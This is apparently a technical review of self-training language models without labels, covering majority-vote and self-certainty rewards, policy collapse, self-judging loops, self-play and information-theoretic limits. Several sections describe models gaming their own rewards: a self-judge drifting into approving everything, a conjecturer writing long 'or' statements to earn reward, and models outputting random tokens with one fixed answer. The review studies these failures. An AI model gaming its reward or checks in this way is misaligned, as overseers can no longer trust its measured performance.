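Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested whether the benefit carries over to new problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using votes among 32 of its own answers as the reward, with separate runs on three problem sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 past AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. They measured average accuracy on three other competitions. At its peak, each run had roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. The MATH and AIME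 runs matched the peak accuracy of runs trained with correct answers. The DAPO run reached about 75% of the final accuracy of the run trained with correct answers.

Confidence rewards have produced similar early results. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used the model's self-certainty as the only reward. Its method, Intuitor, matched GRPO with an answer key on mathematics and sometimes did better on code and instruction following.

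Training a model toward the answer it already favors on each problem can improve its results on new problems only if training on one problem changes its answers to others. He et al. tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single problems. In 22 of 25 cases, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. They then trained on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and in each case the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. The model had also learned to answer those two problems correctly when trained on them directly, so its answers to them were probably easy to change, and the result may not hold for a random sample of problems.

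In another run, they chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was wrong and trained on the votes. After 100 steps none of the labels was correct, but scores on two mathematics competitions still went up. An early rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the votes were supplying correct answers. Neither does the doubling on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since the same model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards. Some of each gain may come from greater overall confidence or better formatting.

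### How the models collapse

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This failure, in which a model gives nearly the same output for every problem while its measured reward is high, is called policy collapse. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar drop in accuracy.

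Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every problem, so a model trained for long enough should end up doing that. This shows that collapse is possible but not that it is necessary, because a model also earns the maximum if it always answers each problem with its first choice for that problem, or if it is always right.

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, again trained on DAPO, and found that the way a model fails depends on the formula:

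| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass over the data |
| Probability of the text | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability, average entropy | Answers filled up with repetition |

The second and third rows follow from arithmetic. If every token has probability 0.9, a text of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003, so rewarding the probability favors short texts. Rewarding the average log-probability per token removes this bias but favors predictable padding. A model can add 900 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.99, to its 100-token answer and raise the average from −0.105 to −0.020.

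Nearly every setting tested for the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results across more models and subjects. With 1,024 training problems, self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. The majority vote helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. These results are compatible with the findings on Intuitor, because a reward can help for a few hundred steps and do harm later. But they count against the claim in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that computing self-certainty with the current model guards against exploitation of the reward.

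He and colleagues propose measuring how long a model takes to collapse. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy, the agreement between the model's reward and the true one, falls below 1%. Across seven models it ranged from 14 to 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up collapse. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, and the measurement used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. Their definition of reward accuracy requires an answer key, although they describe the measurement as needing no labels.

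### Why collapse needs many problems

The number of training problems strongly affects stability. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each, and the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and found that the KL divergence from the original model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. Shafayat et al. offer the related explanation that on 30 test problems the votes quickly become unanimous, which makes the advantages zero and stops training.

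Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a calculation. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The logit for + on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is shared by all of them. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a certain number or answer format. With a vote among three answers, the average push on one problem is

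$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of +. The push is positive if the model leans towards + and negative if it leans towards −.

Each problem's own parameter gets an update only when that problem comes up, but every problem updates the shared one. On average, with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. If half of them lean towards + and half equally far towards −, this average is zero and each problem settles on its own first choice, as in the calculation above.

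If chance moves all the logits slightly towards +, the problems that lean towards + produce a stronger push, and those that lean towards − produce a weaker one. The average push is then no longer zero, and it moves the shared parameter further towards +. This feedback continues as long as $F$ has a positive slope, which it does while $p$ is between 0.21 and 0.79. Once the model is more certain than that, a shift common to all the logits shrinks again.

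So there is a race between the problems becoming certain and the shared shift growing. More problems mean fewer visits to each, so they take longer to become certain, while the shift grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$. If every problem starts at a logit of $\pm a$, the shift grows in total by a factor of $e^\Lambda$, with

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{0.096}{F(a)},$$

where 0.096 is the largest value that $F$ can take. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in when $\Lambda$ is about 2.6. For $\lambda=0.1$ and a starting probability of 0.62 for the preferred answer, that means about 500 problems. With fewer, accuracy stays near its starting level of 80%. With more, every problem converges on the same answer, accuracy falls to 50%, and the reward approaches 1. The similarity to the threshold that He and colleagues found means little, because Ding chose the value of $\lambda$.

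Ding then tested the explanation on a small neural network that decides whether the sum of three digits exceeds the sum of three others. One version could not shift all its answers in the same direction, because swapping the two groups of digits always reversed its output, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, the network did collapse, and it collapsed more often when the bias was stronger. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse.

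The theory is much less useful for predicting which network will collapse. Predictions based on the network's initial state were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with a predicted risk of almost zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, which have many shared directions that change during training.

Shared parameters therefore appear to cause both the gains on new problems and the collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both effects in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, a school mathematics competition. After training on votes, the model solved some problems that the initial vote had got wrong, possibly because related problems share a method. It also failed some that the initial vote had got right, which the paper attributes to repeated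 rewards for wrong majorities.

### Keeping the answers varied

Hwang and Hwang study a different loss of variety, in which the model settles on one answer to each problem. They ask how strong a pull towards variety has to be to prevent it. Their simplest case rewards each answer by its own probability and adds a pull of strength $c$ towards equal probabilities for all $n$ answers. If one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

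$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M).$$

This gives three regimes. Below $c=1/n$, the model always commits to one leading answer. Above $c=n/(4(n-1))$, it always ends with equal probabilities. In between, the outcome depends on its starting probabilities. The boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278 for ten answers, and 0.333 and 0.375 for the three-answer model. Preventing the model from committing to one answer by making all answers equally likely is hardly a success, since the model loses whatever it knew about the problem.

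A bonus for rare answers is less drastic. It adds $-c\log(\text{the answer's share of the group})$ to each sampled answer's reward. If seven of eight answers agree, each of the seven gets $1+c\log(8/7)$ and the other gets $c\log 8$. The rare answer scores higher if $c\log 7>1$, which requires $c$ above 0.514. This threshold applies if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. That division roughly triples the weight of the vote in such a group, so a bonus added afterwards must be up to three times as strong. Raising the sampling temperature, by contrast, only changes how fast the model settles on one answer.

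The experiment on 128 problems agreed with this threshold. Without a bonus, the model came to give a single answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of the problems that counted. With $c=0.6$ added before the division, this happened on at most 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division did not help. The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a separate scoring model |
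|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.4% | not compared | 60.3% |
| Trained on votes | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained on votes with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept correct answers available but eliminated nearly all of the gain in pass@1. When a separate model chose among 32 answers, the model without this training did best.

Hwang and Hwang also prove a limit on all such methods. If training on a single problem treats every answer alike, it preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. Encouraging variety can affect whether the model concentrates its probability on one answer, and how strongly, but it can't raise the right answer above a wrong one that started out as the most probable. In a real model, shared parameters can change the order, which can help or hurt.

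### Remedies and what they bring in

Other proposals try to improve the votes or to stop before the damage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight each answer by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, and hold separate votes within subgroups so that the model trains towards more than one answer. They report relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC. The main remedies differ in whether they use an outside signal:

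| Remedy | Source | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy on labelled problems peaks | Shafayat and colleagues | Yes |
| Take the votes once, from the original model | Shafayat and colleagues | No |
| Train on the problems the model most often gets right | Shafayat and colleagues | Yes |
| Train on the problems with the largest majorities | Shafayat and colleagues | No |
| Train on at most 128 problems | He and colleagues | No, if fixed in advance |
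| Weight votes by confidence | Wang and colleagues | No |
| Add a bonus for rare answers | Hwang and Hwang | No |
| Add a bonus for balanced answers across problems | Ding | No labels, but an assumption about the answers |
| Fine-tune on verified reasoning first | Rahman and colleagues | Yes |

Taking the majority vote once, before training, is probably the most attractive label-free option. Because the labels never change, a model can't earn a high reward by giving the same answer to everything. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels made training much more stable than votes from the changing model did, with about the same accuracy. However, when the majority answer is wrong, the model keeps training on that wrong label.

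Choosing easy problems also worked well. Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three passes and reached an accuracy comparable to that from training on the whole set with correct answers. Selecting problems by the size of the majority among the model's answers achieved this without an answer key. Easy problems might help because, as Ding's calculation suggests, problems on which the model is already confident don't amplify a shared shift.

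Ding's own remedy is less successful. It rewards the model for using + and − equally often across a batch, which prevents it from giving the same answer to everything. But accuracy still fell to chance, because the model settled on another rule that balanced its answers and had nothing to do with the sums. The remedy also assumes that the correct answers are roughly balanced, which a developer may know only from having seen those answers.

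Early stopping needs few labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and accuracy on them peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests. The labels matter because the reward keeps rising through the collapse, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

Rahman and colleagues found that models that failed with weak rewards had often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, as judged by another language model. Before starting reinforcement learning, they therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed with every kind of weak reward, on 43,500 worked solutions with correct final answers. Majority-vote training then improved the model, and improved it more if it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not have this effect. The worked solutions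 bring in far more outside information than the labels that the vote was meant to replace. Even the vote-only runs used some outside information, because the researchers had kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

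## The model as judge of its own answers and author of its own problems

Confidence rewards and majority votes use only the probabilities with which the model writes its answers. A developer can instead show the model a finished answer and ask whether it is correct. The model then reads the whole answer and computes a new probability, that of the word "yes". Checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051, for example, is much easier than finding those two factors. A model may therefore recognise correct answers that it seldom writes, without any outside signal.

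In the three-answer model, the verdicts could therefore depend on whether A or B is correct, even though the probabilities do not. Experiments are needed to determine how often real verdicts carry such information.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the value of a model's verdicts before any training takes place. Let $J(p)$ be the accuracy of answers sampled from $p$, and let $w(y)$ be the weight that the verdict gives to answer $y$ (for a filter, 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if not). The generation–verification gap is the accuracy gained by reweighting:

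$$\text{gap} = J(p^w) - J(p), \qquad p^w(y) \propto p(y)\,w(y).$$

Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. On a problem with pass rate $c$, the gap is

$$\frac{c(1-c)(t-f)}{ct+(1-c)f}.$$

With $t=0.8$ and $f=0.4$, filtering raises the toy model's accuracy from 50% to 67% if A is correct, and from 30% to 46% if B is correct. A confidence reward can help only if A is correct. Filtering can help even with quite a bad judge, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

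The relative gap divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible there, $1-c$. For a filter on one problem, this is the factor that scaled the first update in the earlier calculation for imperfect verifiers.

That calculation assumed that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. A judge with the same blind spots as the writer is less useful. Suppose B is correct, but the judge accepts A 90% of the time, B 80% and C 10%. If each round of training fits the accepted answers exactly and the judge stays the same, accuracy rises from 30% to 34% in the first round, because the judge rejects most Cs. It then falls to 32% in the second round, drops below 30% in the third, and eventually approaches zero.

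Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from each of a range of base models and had the same model judge every answer once. For the Qwen-2 family, the table gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the points gained by filtering:

| Model size | School mathematics | Trivia | 4×4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% (+0.6) | 6.5% (−0.1) | 0.7% (−0.1) |
| 1.5B | 48.8% (+2.8) | 13.9% (0.0) | 0.6% (0.0) |
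| 7B | 76.4% (+2.0) | 29.1% (+0.8) | 2.1% (−0.1) |
| 72B | 81.7% (+2.1) | 41.5% (+0.3) | 8.8% (+17.0) |

The trivia result makes sense, because a model that never learned a fact can't recover it by rereading its own answer. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a grid is easy in principle. Only the largest models could do it well enough to benefit from filtering, which nearly tripled their accuracy.

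In mathematics, the relative gap tends to grow with pretraining computation, from 1.6% to 14.3% across the four Qwen-2 models. Song and colleagues say it grows monotonically when the judge reasons before giving a score, but their figures for the older Qwen-1.5 family dip from 6.9% at 4 billion parameters to 5.5% at 7 billion. They also used the acceptance thresholds that worked best, so labels had some influence on the reported gaps.

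They then trained four Qwen-1.5 models on their own accepted answers for several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. Replacing the 7B model's verdicts with correct labels prevented the fall at large $k$, which suggests that the model had been settling on wrong answers that its judge accepted, as in the example with A.

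### When training changes the judge as well

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, is an early example of a loop in which the judge also changes. According to *SPADE* (2026), one model writes answers and judges them, then is trained on these judgements as preference data, which should improve both skills over successive rounds. Song and colleagues note that its performance also levelled off after a few rounds.

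Training the judge along with the writer adds a term to the gradient. Write $r_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the judge approves answer $y$. The expected reward is $\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r_\theta(y)$, and both factors now depend on the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big].$$

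Here $J$ is the judged reward, not the true accuracy. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes approved answers more likely. The second raises the judge's approval of answers the model already writes. If the judge approves every answer equally often, the first term is zero by the score-function identity, and training only makes the judge more lenient.

The second term can be larger than the first even when the judge is informative. Suppose the judge that approves correct answers with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.4 also has a leniency parameter that shifts the logits of both probabilities. If B is correct, the first term pushes B's logit up by 0.084, while the second pushes the leniency parameter up by 0.216. Once leniency has risen by 3, the judge approves 99% of correct answers and 93% of wrong ones, and the push on B's logit has shrunk to 0.012.

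The policy gradient includes both terms if the program treats the answer and the verdict as one text and rewards "yes", because the score of the combined text is the sum of the two scores. The second term drops out if the program trains only on the answer and treats the reward as a fixed number. Even then, training can change the verdicts because the parameters are shared, and the model can still learn to write answers that its judge wrongly approves.

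In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested a shared judge on instruction following, using Cohere's Command R7B. A typical prompt requires exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 had turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that the judge marked as satisfied. They measured progress on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check.

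The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves nearly every item whether or not the answer satisfies it. They say they trained both roles jointly on the judge's own reward, so the second term was probably present.

Runs with frozen judges help separate the two problems. With the initial model as a frozen judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, essentially unchanged. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it was 82.4%. Command R7B's verdicts were therefore of little use for this task from the start, and letting them change during training made the reward harmful.

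The proposed repair has three parts:

- The judge votes several times on each item, which reduces noise in the reward.
- The model also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on recent answers where its votes were lopsided enough to serve as labels.
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on answers that failed at least one item.

With three votes, labelled examples and a weak penalty, the model reached 75.6%. Adding its own recent answers raised this to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. That is 3 points above the start, compared with more than 8 for the frozen GPT-OSS-20B. The labelled examples and the checklists are both outside signals. The runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the repair would prevent a collapse over 400.

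### Filtering answers before training

Lee and Liang avoid a changing judge by having the original model check all the answers before training starts. Their method, Self-Verified Distillation, works as follows:

1. The model writes up to eight answers to each question, without seeing a reference answer.
2. From the answer alone, the model guesses what the question was, then checks whether its guess matches the real question.
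3. The model checks the answer for factual and logical errors, and then for complete correctness.
4. The program repeats each check up to five times and accepts an answer only if every verdict is positive.
5. The model trains on the first accepted answer to each question.

Unfiltered answers made Qwen3-4B worse at programming but better at mathematics and science. The filtered results below use eight answers and five repetitions:

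| Tests | Before training | Unfiltered answers | Filtered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2026, HMMT | 59.3%, 39.3% | 62.3%, 41.0% | 69.3%, 46.0% |
| Science: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | 50.8%, 8.5% | 56.1%, 9.7% | 60.4%, 10.0% |
| Programming: LiveCodeBench v5, v6 | 45.1%, 37.5% | 43.0%, 36.4% | 49.0%, 41.9% |

(The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points in mathematics is the sum over two tests. The average is 8.4.)

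These filtered results look better than those of most other settings. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of the number of answers and the number of repetitions. On average, training on filtered answers gained 3.9 points in mathematics, 3.6 in science and 2.3 in programming, compared with 2.4, 3.3 and −1.6 for unfiltered answers. In programming, every filtered setting beat the unfiltered one. In science only four of the nine did, so most of the gain there probably comes from something other than the verdicts, such as sampling at temperature 0.8 with truncation.

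The form of the check also mattered. In mathematics, the average gain was 4.9 points instead of 8.4 when the check was a single prompt, also repeated five times, asking whether the answer was correct.

Lee and Liang also applied the filter to the untrained model's answers at test time. This raised its scores to 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT, but required up to 168 calls to the model per problem. The trained model did slightly better with one call. Training thus seems to have taught the model to produce roughly the answers the filter could already select, as the generation–verification gap predicts.

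Apart from the labelled tests used to choose checkpoints, the method meets the strict reading of "no new signal".

### What a second, frozen model adds

A frozen judge from another model family removes the second gradient term and is less likely to miss the same errors as the writer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses such a model's log-probability for each token as the reward, rather than its verdicts. If $q$ is the second model's distribution, the expected total reward for a text is that model's negative expected log loss, $-D(p_\theta\,\|\,q) - H(p_\theta)$. Raising this reward pulls the writer towards the second model and lowers the writer's entropy.

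They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way on open-ended prompts. Two other language models then compared its answers with the untrained model's on 805 prompts, where a win rate of 50% would mean no difference:

| Model that supplies the reward | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| A network with random weights | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it, from Google | 70.0% |

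Most of the improvement didn't require a second model. The further 7 points may come from Gemma's independence, but Gemma is also larger and trained to follow instructions. A larger Qwen model gave no more gain than the small one, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain the difference. Song and colleagues had found that filtering the same model's answers generally helps more when the judge is more capable.

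A second model counts as an outside signal here because its probabilities reflect training that the first model didn't have. This method is therefore closer to learning from a teacher than to self-improvement.

### Problems that the model writes itself

In all these methods, people supplied the problems. In self-play, the model proposes problems in one role and solves them in another. This could provide an endless supply of problems at the right difficulty. A model can also sometimes write a problem it couldn't solve, if a program can compute the answer.

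*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a Python interpreter for this purpose. It lists its own training data as "No data", next to rivals that used between 2,000 and 484,000 curated problems. That is accurate about the problems, but the interpreter supplies correct answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied a loop of this kind on Qwen3-4B-Base, starting from 32 seed tasks:

1. In the proposer role, the model writes a Python function and an input.
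2. The interpreter runs the function twice. A gate admits the task only if both runs succeed and give the same output.
3. In the solver role, the same model predicts the output 16 times.
4. The solver's reward is either 1 for a correct prediction or the share of the 16 predictions that agree with it.
5. The proposer's reward is the share of fresh attempts on which the solver fails.
6. GRPO updates the shared parameters, and the loop repeats.

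They varied the rewards and switched the gate on and off. They also repeated the experiment in a tiny language of their own, in which every valid program has exactly one output:

| Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy (start 14%) | Tiny-language accuracy (start 53%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
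| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the gate on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct outputs. In one of these runs, neither reward used the interpreter's outputs, so the interpreter influenced training only through the gate. The gate provided information about which problems were well defined, but not about their answers.

Without the gate, the solver's answers became consistent but wrong. The difference between its reward and its true accuracy, which measures the quality of the self-made labels, approached 1 within about 200 steps. Training runs on Python that rewarded correct outputs failed instead because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied with each execution, leaving no stable answer to learn.

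Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable. It was enough in their runs, but those lasted at most 700 steps, and majority-vote training on fixed, well-defined mathematics problems has collapsed after around 1,000 steps. Some of the rise from 14% may also come from learning the expected answer format.

They also let a share of the failed programs through the gate, using agreement as the reward. Letting through 5% raised the difference between reward and true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44 but barely changed test accuracy (67.4% to 66.8%). At 20%, test accuracy was still 65.1%, but at 40% it was 0.4%. The labels can therefore get much worse before test accuracy drops noticeably.

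Even the stable runs stopped improving. In the run that rewarded correct outputs, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old tasks, and then stagnated. By the end of the strictly gated run in the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the training set. Letting in more faulty programs didn't help. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the proposer's limited ability to write new problems of suitable difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

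### Harder problems, worse labels

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in 2025, does not use an interpreter. According to *SPADE*, it trains two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes questions and is rewarded when the Solver gives different answers to the same question. The Solver then trains on the questions, using its own most common answer to each one as the label. This did better than using one model for both roles, but progress levelled off after a few rounds.

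The design itself is a likely cause. Suppose the Solver is calibrated, so an answer that gets half the votes is correct half the time. The Challenger earns the highest reward for questions that split the votes evenly, and the labels on those questions are wrong about half the time. So the labels get worse as the Challenger gets better at its job. An interpreter avoids this problem because its outputs are as reliable for hard programs as for easy ones.

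*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, starts with some labelled problems and has the model label others that people wrote. It trains no Challenger to find questions that divide the votes. The accuracy of the model's labels rose steadily over three rounds, even as the selected problems became harder.

Other loops also tend to make most of their gains early. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes and answers questions that require searching for information. Both roles improved substantially in the first round, but later rounds soon brought little or no further gain. *MM-Zero* (2026) is an exception. Its 8-billion-parameter model for images and text improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, which is too early to know where it would stop.

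Several projects try to get past the plateau by adding more outside input. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger examples of human-written problems and mixes such problems into the Solver's training. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes each optimisation problem as a description in words, a mathematical model and code that calls a solver program. The solver role gets only the description and must reconstruct the model and code. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that self-play works remarkably well where a program can verify the results.

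### Aiming at unsolved theorems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran one of the longest tests of self-play, with more than 6 billion generated tokens. Their aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. They used three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as a Solver, a Conjecturer and a Guide. Each round has four steps:

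1. For every theorem still unsolved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related one.
2. The Solver attempts each original and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The Conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies difficulty by the Guide's score for relevance and clarity. Theorems that the Solver never proves, or proves most easily, earn nothing.

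The Guide stays frozen, so training can't make it more lenient. It doesn't judge whether proofs are correct either, since Lean does that.

Over 200 rounds, self-play did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. A curve fitted to the results predicts a long-run solve rate 7% higher. Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved.

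When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to earn its reward by writing long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its theorems took this form, compared with less than 10% of the original ones, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Solver could prove more of these theorems than of the Guide-approved ones, but they didn't help it with the original problems.

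Still, the Guide's effect on the final result was small. The predicted long-run solve rate was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved theorem mattered more. When the researchers removed both the theorem and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the Conjecturer also reduced the gain, because the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the frozen Conjecturer could write.

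The choice of algorithm for training the Solver mattered just as much. With one popular method, the Solver's entropy collapsed, and it came to prove each theorem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of theorem, so it stopped learning, and the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared.

The 7B model eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter relative did with four attempts per theorem. This is weaker evidence of ability than it seems, because the smaller model had made 6.3 million attempts by then, including attempts at its own theorems. Its total also includes every theorem it proved at any point in training, so it measures how well the method searches for proofs of a fixed set of theorems, not how well the model would do on new ones.

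The system had a good deal of outside help: the Lean checker, the target theorems, GPT-5 mini to remove faulty ones, and 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to teach the Guide its output format. The researchers also read the generated theorems during a long test run and revised the Guide's instructions whenever they saw a new flaw. They expect a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it to recognise which theorems soon lead to a proof of the target. Lean would again provide the labels for that training.

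## Extra context, extra computation and the limits set by information theory

A proof checker or a code interpreter adds a signal to the training loop that the model did not have. According to a well-known argument from information theory, a loop without such a signal can't teach a model anything new. The argument is valid, but it applies only to what a model can know about the world, and a model can get a question wrong even when it has all the information it needs to answer it.

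### The data-processing inequality, round by round

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If a program computes $Z$ from $Y$, perhaps with random noise that has nothing to do with $X$, then

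$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Rewriting a witness statement can make it clearer, but it adds no evidence about the crime.

In the toy example, suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct, so there is one bit to learn. The three-answer model has the same parameters in both cases, so they contain 0 bits about which answer is correct. Anything a program computes from those parameters also contains 0 bits about it, including a billion samples and every model trained on those samples.

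Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to a training loop one round at a time. Let $X$ be what the model should learn and $P_t$ its parameters at round $t$. They assume that:

1. The model writes data $Q_t$ using only $P_t$ and random noise.
2. The training program computes $P_{t+1}$ using only $P_t$, $Q_t$ and random noise.
3. Neither step uses any signal about $X$ beyond what $P_t$ contains, and the noise is independent of $X$.

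Then

$$I(X;P_{t+1}) \le I\big(X;(P_t,Q_t)\big) = I(X;P_t).$$

The inequality on the left is the data-processing inequality. The equality holds because $Q_t$ comes from $P_t$ and noise, so it adds no information about $X$. Repeating the step shows that after any number of rounds, the model has at most the information about $X$ that it started with. This holds for every sampling method and training algorithm that meets the assumptions.

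The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. That assumption fails if training uses outside data or answer keys, or if a developer chooses the temperature by test score. Human-written prompts can also break it, because someone who asks why a bridge collapsed has told the model that it did.

It is hard to see how a model could learn new facts about the world from its own samples. A model whose training text ends in 2025, for example, can't find out who won an election in 2026 by writing about it. One training run might lead it to favour the winner by luck, but nothing in the process would distinguish that run from one that led it to favour the loser.

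### Accuracy can rise while information stays the same

The inequality doesn't limit how well a model uses its information. Suppose a model's parameters record whether A or B is correct, but the model always gives the other answer. It has the full bit of information about the correct answer, but its accuracy is 0%. Reversing its answers would raise accuracy to 100% and leave the mutual information at one bit.

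The inequality hardly applies in mathematics. As Mao and colleagues point out, a mathematical question $X$ with a unique answer $Y$ already fixes that answer, so $H(Y\mid X)=0$. For example, the product of 83 and 97 is always 8,051, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to do the multiplication rather than lacked evidence.

This fits an earlier finding by Song and colleagues. When the largest Qwen-2 model filtered its own answers, it did much better on Sudoku, where the clues determine the solution, but hardly any better on trivia.

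Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, and each time accuracy rose, levelled off and fell. The inequality allows all three, so these results also show how little it predicts. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15, while pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. However, that run does not seem to have been a closed loop, since its verifier compared the model's answers with the correct ones.

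They did find a way to stop in time without labels. After each round, they train a small model on that round's text and measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. They end the training when the difference stays near zero for two rounds, because the loop has then stopped producing anything new. This raised average accuracy across the six methods from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of what they could have reached by using labels to pick the best checkpoint. Shafayat and colleagues had needed some labelled problems to decide when to stop.

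### Measures that take computation into account

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited time. Mao and colleagues therefore use V-information, which asks how much a limited family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z).$$

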